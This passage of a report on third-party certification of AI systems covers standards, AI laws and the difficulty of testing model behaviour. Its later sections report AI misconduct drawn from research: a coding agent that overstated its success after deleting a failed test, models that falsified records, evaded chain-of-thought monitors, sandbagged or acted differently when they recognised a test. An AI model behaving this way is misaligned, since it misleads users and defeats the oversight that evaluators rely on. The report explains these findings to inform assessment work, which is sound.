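| ISO/IEC 42006 | The certifier | Rules for auditing AI management systems | Accreditor | No |
| SOC 2 | Controls over information systems | AICPA's criteria | Licensed accountant | No |
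| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | More than 50 controls | AIUC tests, an AIUC-accredited firm audits | Yes, every quarter |
| AI Verify toolkit | A model and the processes around it | 11 principles, no pass mark | The company itself | Yes, for some principles |
| Singapore's 2025 pilot | A working application | Risks of the particular use | Outside testing firm | Yes, no certificate |

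### A self-certified emotion reader

Two academic studies published in 2026 applied an assessment method to real systems. Autischer and colleagues in Graz, Austria, tried to certify the software behind RIOT, an art installation. A webcam records a visitor's face as they watch a film, and the story changes with the emotion the software detects. The team used the AI assessment catalogue of the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect evidence on each and use it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

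In earlier papers, the researchers applied the catalogue to RIOT's original software but could only list its faults, because nobody still maintained it. This time they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 53.88% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time if the four were equally common.

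Technical tests then found that the model typically gave its chosen answer a confidence of only about 27%, which the accuracy figures did not show. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was 1.38. The maximum for four categories is about 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4), reached when each has a probability of 25%. The model therefore barely favored one emotion over the other three, even when it chose the right one. The training data also didn't record age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

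The team built a larger network, added a third collection of photographs, and used software to label the faces by sex, race and age group. The team also trained the model on images altered to imitate poor light, blur and head coverings. The new model reached 68.19% accuracy against a minimum of 60%, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. Accuracy was 69.78% for female faces and 66.22% for male faces. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the researchers considered acceptable. They concluded that the model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

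The improvement is hard to measure from these numbers because the researchers scored the old and new models on different sets of images, so some of the gain may come from the change of test. Higher confidence is also not necessarily better. The old model's accuracy was far higher than its confidence. If the new figures for confidence and accuracy describe the same images, the new model is overconfident.

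The catalogue relies mainly on documentation, but the study's clearest result is that the system's documented accuracy looked acceptable until the researchers examined the model itself. The study could not establish that an independent assessor would have passed the system, because the researchers built, repaired and graded it themselves. They covered two of the catalogue's six subjects and, for lack of time, left out others that they had also rated as medium risk. They make clear that a pass does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act.

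### Carnegie Mellon's prototype

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for outside assessors. It uses "assurance" to mean an examination of both a system's results and how an organisation produced them. With the prototype, an assessor interviews everyone from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each stage of the work, from the original idea to monitoring after launch, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". Process and outcome get separate grades. The final report gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

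The researchers tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already withdrawn, and they interviewed four of the firm's employees. The other was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. It was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people there. They revised their questions after the first pilot. They also presented the method to six experts in AI auditing and governance for ten minutes and asked for their opinions.

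The interviews revealed serious problems. Managers at the private firm had pushed for the tagging tool to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who would use the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. The benefits agency could easily end up in the same position, because claimants who wrongly give up never appear in its records.

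Most of the six experts thought the method was sound and easy to learn, but they had not used it. One found it less suited to general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for third-party assurance. The researchers recruited the experts through professional contacts and referrals, so the group may not be typical. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the work.

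The biggest gap is that the researchers left the method's assessment of results largely untested. They tested how well it investigates a process, but did not collect the data used, the model's recorded performance or the documentation in either pilot. They also define a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A different department of the same company could meet that definition without being independent in ISO/IEC's sense.

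### Do good processes produce safe systems?

Defenders of process certificates argue that how a company works affects what it sells. Tests sample a system's behaviour at one moment, whereas a company with sound habits will also examine the next version, investigate complaints and stop bad ideas early. Kim and colleagues build on this premise, which they call widely accepted, and say they do not try to prove it.

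Their pilots give the premise some support. The tagging tool's users had never wanted it. Measuring its error rate would not have revealed this, but a few questions at the start could have saved the firm the cost of building it. In the emotion study, the catalogue's questions about fairness led the researchers to label their data by age, which let them see that the model was right for only 45.61% of the faces of people over 70. But those questions helped because they led the team to measure the model. A management-system audit that checks whether procedures exist and staff follow them may not lead anyone to do that.

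A certified organisation can follow every procedure and still release an unsafe system. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the company largely decides for itself how much risk to tolerate, so it can record a high error rate, formally accept it and keep its certificate. The emotion study is a mild example. The researchers knew the model performed poorly on people over 70 and could not find more training data, but they passed it on fairness because older people were not the installation's main audience. That decision is defensible for an artwork, but in a care home the same model would misread most residents, even if it were documented just as thoroughly. The researchers acknowledge that other uses would require a fix before certification.

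Neither study compared certified companies with uncertified ones, so such cases do not show that certified companies are no safer. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier review by Kuehnert and others found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. To test their own method properly, Kim and colleagues would want a randomised study that follows organisations for years. Simply counting failures at certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because well-run companies may be more likely to apply for certificates.

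Insurance claims could eventually provide some of the missing evidence, since they record actual losses. But AIUC and its partner insurer would have to publish the claims data, and it would cover only agents that hold the certificate.

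## Where is outside assessment of AI required or promised?

The provider of the benefits chatbot can choose whether to seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate. Governments have begun to require outside assessment of some AI companies. The European Union will require it for certain high-risk systems, and Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. California and Virginia have focused on the assessors, and the White House has obtained promises from six companies. None of these measures would require the provider to have an outsider check the chatbot's answers before the agency starts using it.

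### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documents, and make human oversight possible. The systems must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, hiring, credit scoring, policing or access to public benefits.

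Before selling a high-risk AI system in the EU, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the requirements, and attach the CE mark. Article 43 of the EU AI Act determines who carries out the assessment.

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure that already applies to the product. If medical device law requires a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state, to assess a device, that body also checks whether the device meets the AI requirements.

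Providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems if they have fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment. A commercial version of RIOT's emotion reader would probably fall under this rule, because the Act's biometric category includes software that infers emotions from faces. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the public authority that enforces product rules takes the notified body's place.

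For every other use in Annex III, the provider assesses itself. These uses include AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A European version of the benefits chatbot could well be one of them, although its provider might argue that caseworkers, not the chatbot, evaluate claims. Even if the chatbot is high-risk, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documents and signs the declaration. ISO/IEC calls this first-party assessment.

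According to the Act's preamble, professional certifiers have experience in product safety, but the listed uses carry different kinds of risk, so self-assessment is suitable for an initial phase. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses.

Where a notified body is involved, it examines the quality management system and the technical documents, and can see the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. Its certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a regulated product, and a "substantial modification" of the system requires a new assessment. Of the laws discussed here, the AI Act comes closest to requiring independent tests of behaviour, but only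 for a minority of high-risk systems.

### Presumption of conformity and the late standards

In EU product law, harmonised standards turn phrases such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy into procedures and limits. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write these standards and publishes references to the finished versions in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a provider this presumption.

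In 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The delay hurts providers of biometric systems most, because they cannot choose self-assessment without harmonised standards or substitute specifications. They would all need a notified body, which would have no agreed standard to assess their systems against.

The EU responded by amending the Act in 2026. The requirements for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

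The language model inside the chatbot comes under separate rules for general-purpose models, which do not require a conformity assessment. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Those who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already found acceptable or they cannot find anyone qualified.

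### Illinois audits the developer's promises

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information, but neither required a yearly outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

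The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each "large frontier developer" to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. These developers are companies with annual revenues above $500 million, counting affiliates, that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

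The audit covers the developer's duties under the act's main section. The developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The act does not cover wrong answers about benefits, however many claimants they affect.

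Suppose a developer's framework promises to test each model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the score exceeds a threshold. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the test, recorded the score and added the safeguards. The act does not require the auditor to repeat the test or judge whether the threshold was sensible, so a developer that sets a lax threshold and follows it could pass the audit.

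The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as part of a shift from developers' own disclosures to independent verification. This is accurate even in FedRAMP's narrower sense of "verification", but the act leaves validation largely to the developer. The developer must explain in its framework how it uses third parties to assess its safeguards. It must also summarise in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, but the act sets no minimum for that involvement.

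An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the act does not set up an equivalent of A2LA or FedRAMP to check a firm's competence before it starts work. The developer picks its auditor, and a dispute about the auditor's competence would arise only afterwards.

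The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The signed report must describe any material departures from the requirements, the developer's internal controls, the audit's methods and the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer can make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit.

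A developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about its framework or fails to follow it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A critical report is not in itself an offence. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and the act gives injured people no new right to sue.

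Illinois's emergency management agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. Voluntary promises to the White House would probably not meet that condition.

### California starts with the assessors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about assessors. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations" (IVOs). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

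By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for designating IVOs and set procedures for suspending or removing them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to state the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and remains independent of the companies it assesses. It must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

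Under California's SB 813, no company has to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). Designated IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to publish their findings on any AI system. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any system or model. California is therefore building something like an accreditation programme, but has not yet decided what certification should establish.

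The second law regulates AI auditing more broadly. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

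Registered auditors must give the company a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. They must also avoid interests that could impair their objectivity. The public can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules because a state board already regulates them.

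Registration gives buyers less assurance than accreditation. The official summary describes information that auditors must supply and rules of conduct they must follow, but no test of whether they can assess an AI system. The legislature also relaxed a safeguard. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting one during the audit.

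### Licensed private verifiers

The idea behind IVOs is older than these laws. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes. They proposed this because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to update detailed rules as quickly as the technology changes.

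Competition could also work against safety, because AI companies would choose among the private regulators and some would prefer the most lenient. The model therefore depends on the government being able to tell whether a cheap regulator is effective or careless, which requires some of the expertise the government lacked in the first place.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, was the source of the California bill, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The January 2026 version would have created a separate California AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency instead.

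As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let verifiers apply for a licence from the state's IT agency, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026), but the state ended up with a study instead. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, urged legislators to reject the bill, describing the plan as a broad, mandatory regime that would complicate regulation without clear evidence that it would improve consumer protection or public safety. The complaint about evidence is hard to dismiss, because the studies of assessment methods discussed earlier did not compare assessed companies with unassessed ones.

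The final act passed the two chambers by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, and the governor signed it in April (Fathom, 2026). The act directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effects it would have (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). Among other things, the commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how other states assess AI, and what a framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it first recommends a framework.

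The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the act works as intended. However, the act does not commit Virginia to such a bill, and the coalition has advised lawmakers on such measures. Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*, reported in October that the bill's sponsor, Cliff Hayes, is also confident that the state will regulate AI in 2027. Hayes spoke as a different legislative commission made its own recommendations on AI regulation.

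### Should a certificate protect its holder in court?

An early version of California's SB 813 contained a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. According to *California Senate Bill SB813*, from the bill tracker LegiPlex, private organisations would have certified AI systems, and a legal presumption could have protected developers in civil lawsuits involving certified models.

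The case for protection in court rests on California's scheme being voluntary. An audit costs money, and if it finds faults, an injured customer's lawyers may use the report against the company, so a cautious legal department might advise against commissioning one. Protection would give companies a reason to accept scrutiny and let the state raise its standards without making them mandatory. It would also give juries guidance on what careful AI development looks like.

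The argument against shielding certified companies from lawsuits is that the threat of being sued encourages them to look for problems their assessor missed. A company protected by its certificate has less reason to keep looking and a stronger incentive to choose an assessor who won't be thorough.

In the benefits example, an assessor might certify that the chatbot wrongly turns away no more than one qualifying claimant in a thousand. A woman who qualifies for housing support relies on a wrong answer, never applies, and loses her home. The certificate may still be accurate, since she could be the one in a thousand. If the law presumed that the provider of a certified chatbot had taken reasonable care, she would have to overcome that presumption, and she might need the assessor's records to show that the test included no questions about housing.

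The enacted SB 813 makes an audit performed under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A provider could show the court its audit, and a plaintiff could reply that the assessor never examined cases like theirs. The law also creates no liability solely for failing to follow one of the scheme's standards.

This compromise weakens the incentive to volunteer, because a company cannot know in advance how much weight a court will give its audit. It is still the better choice while test methods are immature. A stronger presumption would make injured people bear the losses from an assessor's mistakes before anyone knows how common those mistakes are.

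### The White House accord

The federal government has no general requirement for outside assessment of AI systems. A June 2026 executive order includes a testing framework, but the administration has not published the framework. Outside assessors therefore cannot use it as a standard, and the public cannot tell what a model must do to pass.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed with President Trump on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

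The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

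The planned controls concern how models behave. The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) refers to monitoring models' alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and ensuring that they do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check such a control by giving a model tasks that encourage it to exceed its permissions and seeing whether the monitoring detects any violation.

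The published commitments set a date for hiring an auditor but not for finishing an audit, so a company that signs a contract on 31 December will have kept its promise even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. The commitments also do not define who qualifies as an auditor, require the companies to publish the findings, or set a penalty for missing a deadline.

The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies keep to its timetable, all six will have hired auditors a year before the Illinois duty begins. Their early audits could show which documents auditors need and which controls auditors can test, if the companies share what they learn.

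### Bills in Congress

The Transformer article *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three major proposals in Congress that would replace promises with legal requirements. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and none would override stronger state rules such as those in Illinois.

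Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when unintended actions by their models harm third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

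Unlike private assessors, government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their fees. But the government would have to recruit them from the same small pool of experts and pay them enough to stay. A power to approve or block a model also goes beyond certification to authorisation.

### Mandatory and voluntary routes

| Measure | Whom it affects | Outside assessment | Main date | What the public can see | If someone fails to comply |
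|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems | Notified body for some systems, self-assessment for most listed uses | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products | Database entries for most listed uses, not full test results | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher for large companies), and removal from the market |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largest frontier developers | Yearly audit of compliance | 1 January 2028 | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
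| California SB 813 | Organisations seeking IVO status | Voluntary | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Criteria for designation | An IVO can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors selling covered audits | No new duty on AI companies | 1 January 2029 | Registry of auditors | Removal and referral to the attorney general |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission | Study only | Report due 1 November 2026 | No audits to publish | No penalty |
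| White House accord | Six companies | External auditor, with no date for findings | Hiring by 31 December 2026 | No commitment to publish findings | No penalty |

The best argument for voluntary assessment is that nobody yet knows how to measure AI safety well enough to write the measurements into law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes benefits of outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. If a law prescribed today's tests, companies would prepare their models for those tests, and assessors would have to keep using them after better ones appeared. A voluntary scheme can change its methods within months. The EU's experience supports this argument.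 It set deadlines for its requirements before the standards were ready, and then had to postpone them.

The best argument for compulsory assessment is that the companies most in need of scrutiny are the least likely to ask for it. A careful company that volunteers pays for an audit its rivals avoid, and may have to delay a release while they go ahead. A law applies the same requirement to all of them. It can also make a company open its records and publish unwelcome findings, while a company that has only made a promise can refuse. Buyers can set similar requirements in their contracts, but only for suppliers that want their business.

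Compulsion does not guarantee access, though, as the dispute over Microsoft's GCC High suggests.

The disagreement is largely about whether good methods will develop before the law requires assessment, or only because it does. Supporters of a mandate can point out that audit firms will invest in tests and train specialists once they know that customers must buy audits. Illinois makes the audit compulsory but lets the developer choose how to evaluate its models, so an auditor can start work before experts agree on how to test a model's behaviour. But the audit shares the main weakness of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the developer sets its own limits.

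## Why is behaviour harder to certify than controls?

The audits that Illinois requires will mostly check whether developers followed their own procedures. An assessor of the benefits chatbot would also have to examine how it answers claimants, because that is what the agency wants to know.

### What makes a control checkable

The chatbot's provider lets only two named employees change its instructions. An assessor can check this control easily because it has a specification (the two names), a location (the permission settings of one system) and a pass condition (every attempt to edit from another account fails). The number of accounts is finite, so the assessor could try them all. As with the firewall, a second assessor who repeated the check should get the same result.

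Some controls are open to interpretation. FedRAMP and Microsoft couldn't agree on how detailed a data-flow diagram should be, and a rule that managers must "adequately" review each release could cause a similar dispute. The parties can usually settle such disputes by writing a more precise specification, but that solves only part of the problem for a requirement such as "the chatbot does not mislead claimants".

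### Where behaviour differs

An assessor must first interpret "mislead". The chatbot might state an income limit correctly but leave out the exception for disabled claimants, or tell someone who certainly qualifies that they "may not". Real AI agents produce similar borderline cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for real users. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Zhang classifies this as overselling success, and found severe cases in about 2% of sessions. An assessor who regarded some of them as careless summaries would report a lower rate for the same agents.

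A good definition also counts excessive caution as a failure. A chatbot that answered every question with "please ask a caseworker" wouldn't help anyone, even though it would never mislead them. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to define exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and to count excessive refusals as failures alongside harmful answers.

Claimants can also describe their circumstances in endless ways, with spelling mistakes, missing facts and two questions in one sentence. The assessor therefore has to choose a sample, and the choice can greatly change the result. OpenAI built some of its tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, from cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary use.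 Anthropic urges similar caution about failure rates from its audits, because its researchers deliberately search for situations in which models misbehave. Hard cases are useful for finding faults, but no matter how large the sample, a claim about "one in a thousand conversations" needs conversations like those that claimants will actually have.

Outputs vary between runs as well. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a claimant who asks the same question twice may get a right answer and then a wrong one. Testers therefore repeat their questions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI safety firm Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times when it tests whether agents cheat at their tasks.

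Users also adapt to the system. A claimant who gets a discouraging answer may rephrase the question until the chatbot gives a better one, and a fraudster may try hundreds of versions. OpenAI tests for this with automated attackers that adjust to the model's replies. If the attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

A high score for single attempts can therefore give false comfort. In an OpenAI test of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. If attempts were independent, its chance of resisting 100 in a row would be about 81% (0.9979¹⁰⁰). An attacker who learns from each failure would probably do better than this.

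Finally, test results depend on how the model is set up. Srivastava (2026) argues in *R-BED*, which proposes an evaluation method, that what an organisation decides to deploy is a "configured system": the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Small changes to this configuration can affect behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a fictional situation in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Software companies routinely give rented models new names, so an assessor should test the chatbot under the name that claimants will see.

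### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim it measures. A quiz about benefit rules might measure whether the chatbot can recall income limits. It would be a poor measure of whether a worried claimant who leaves out half the facts gets sound advice, even if the provider called it a "claimant safety test". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

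Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied a clear failure of construct validity at OpenAI. The tests they examined are meant to measure whether an agent responds safely when it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. They compared six models' test results with comparable decisions the same models made in production (real use).

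All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was for. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved scores substantially in opposite directions.

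The scores therefore depended partly on how well a model inferred the purpose of the test. In this study, the tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. That is less dangerous than the opposite error, but a certifier could not have known which error the tests made without the production data. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, and no real decision matches a test exactly. Changing the instructions gave better evidence than comparing the models, because only the description of the test differed.

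One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a June 2026 paper from OpenAI, describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would behave in them. If a chatbot has not yet launched, its assessor has no such conversations. But the agency may have years of letters, emails and calls from claimants, which would make better test material than questions the provider's engineers invented.

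### When the grader is wrong

No assessor can read a hundred thousand chatbot answers, so testers often use a second language model to grade them. The grader needs testing too, because even a small error rate can distort the results. If one chatbot answer in a thousand is wrong, a grader that marks one in a hundred correct answers as errors would produce about ten false errors for every real one.

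A grader can also share the weaknesses of the model it marks. Kutasov and colleagues tried using the preference model, which scores answers during Claude's training, to select examples of good conduct for training Claude. They got better results from a language model with specific instructions about the misconduct to exclude. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude itself at that time, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in the situations the examples covered. If a chatbot and its grader misread a benefits rule in the same way, the grader will mark the chatbot's mistake as correct.

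Ambiguous wording causes other errors. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) used a grader to find reasoning in which a model recognised that its alignment was being tested. They attribute some of the grader's labels to ambiguous wording, such as a model's remark that "tasks of this game" usually involve an ethical decision. Models also used some ordinary words in unexpected senses that changed during training, and the researchers discovered this only through extensive manual review.

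Mistakes elsewhere in the testing software can have the same effect. OpenAI published health scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and corrected them on 22 September because of an error in the evaluation setup. A certifier can reduce these risks by having people who know benefits law check a sample of the grader's decisions. The sample should include answers the grader passed, since any errors it missed would be among them.

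### Evaluation awareness

A firewall handles an assessor's traffic like anyone else's, but a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They can often detect it in the model's chain of thought, the working notes it produces before answering, and can also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3, an OpenAI model, through training meant to improve its abilities. It became ten times as likely to mention that it was in an alignment test, although the training included no alignment tests. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for OpenAI, measured how often later models said they were being tested. Anthropic measures awareness from its models' internal activity, and the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) compares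 the figures across four models in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

| Source of the figures | What the researchers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen and Nitishinskaya | Alignment-test samples in which the model mentioned such a test | o3, early in training | 2% |
| | | o3, later in training | 20.6% |
| Apollo, in Forkast | Samples in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test | A version of GPT-5.5 | 43% |
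| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% |
| Anthropic, in cheema | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of awareness were linked to a choice the model made | Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| | | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| | | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| | | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The three sets of figures use different tests and definitions, so the two 43% results do not mean the same thing. The drop between the two models Apollo tested is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised as many and mentioned it less often.

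OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, although the two models scored similarly on most alignment tests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, which makes the chain of thought a less reliable guide to what the model has recognised. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI's position is worsening even if scores stay level, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time.

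A model's awareness of being evaluated matters to a certifier only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change in behaviour when they told agents about the evaluation without explaining its purpose. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier research on o3, which found that awareness affected how often the model misbehaved. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

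Better behaviour can also be hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of its capability training and its release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples. Reasoning about grading or oversight, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped writing about oversight. The AI publication Transformer reported that Apollo did not consider GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned, because it so often recognised the tests. OpenAI conceded in its system card that it would probably fail to catch the model secretly underperforming on purpose.

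Evaluation awareness is less of a risk for the benefits agency than for a company that gives an agent access to its bank account. A question about housing support looks much the same whether an assessor or a claimant types it. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's study, o3 never concluded that it was in an alignment test while doing ability tests, which were hard engineering tasks. But reasoning about grading in general increased on the ability tests, so a certifier cannot assume that ordinary questions are unaffected.

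### Training to the test

Developers use tests to find faults, then train those faults out of their models. This is good practice, but it can make the same tests useless as evidence for a certificate.

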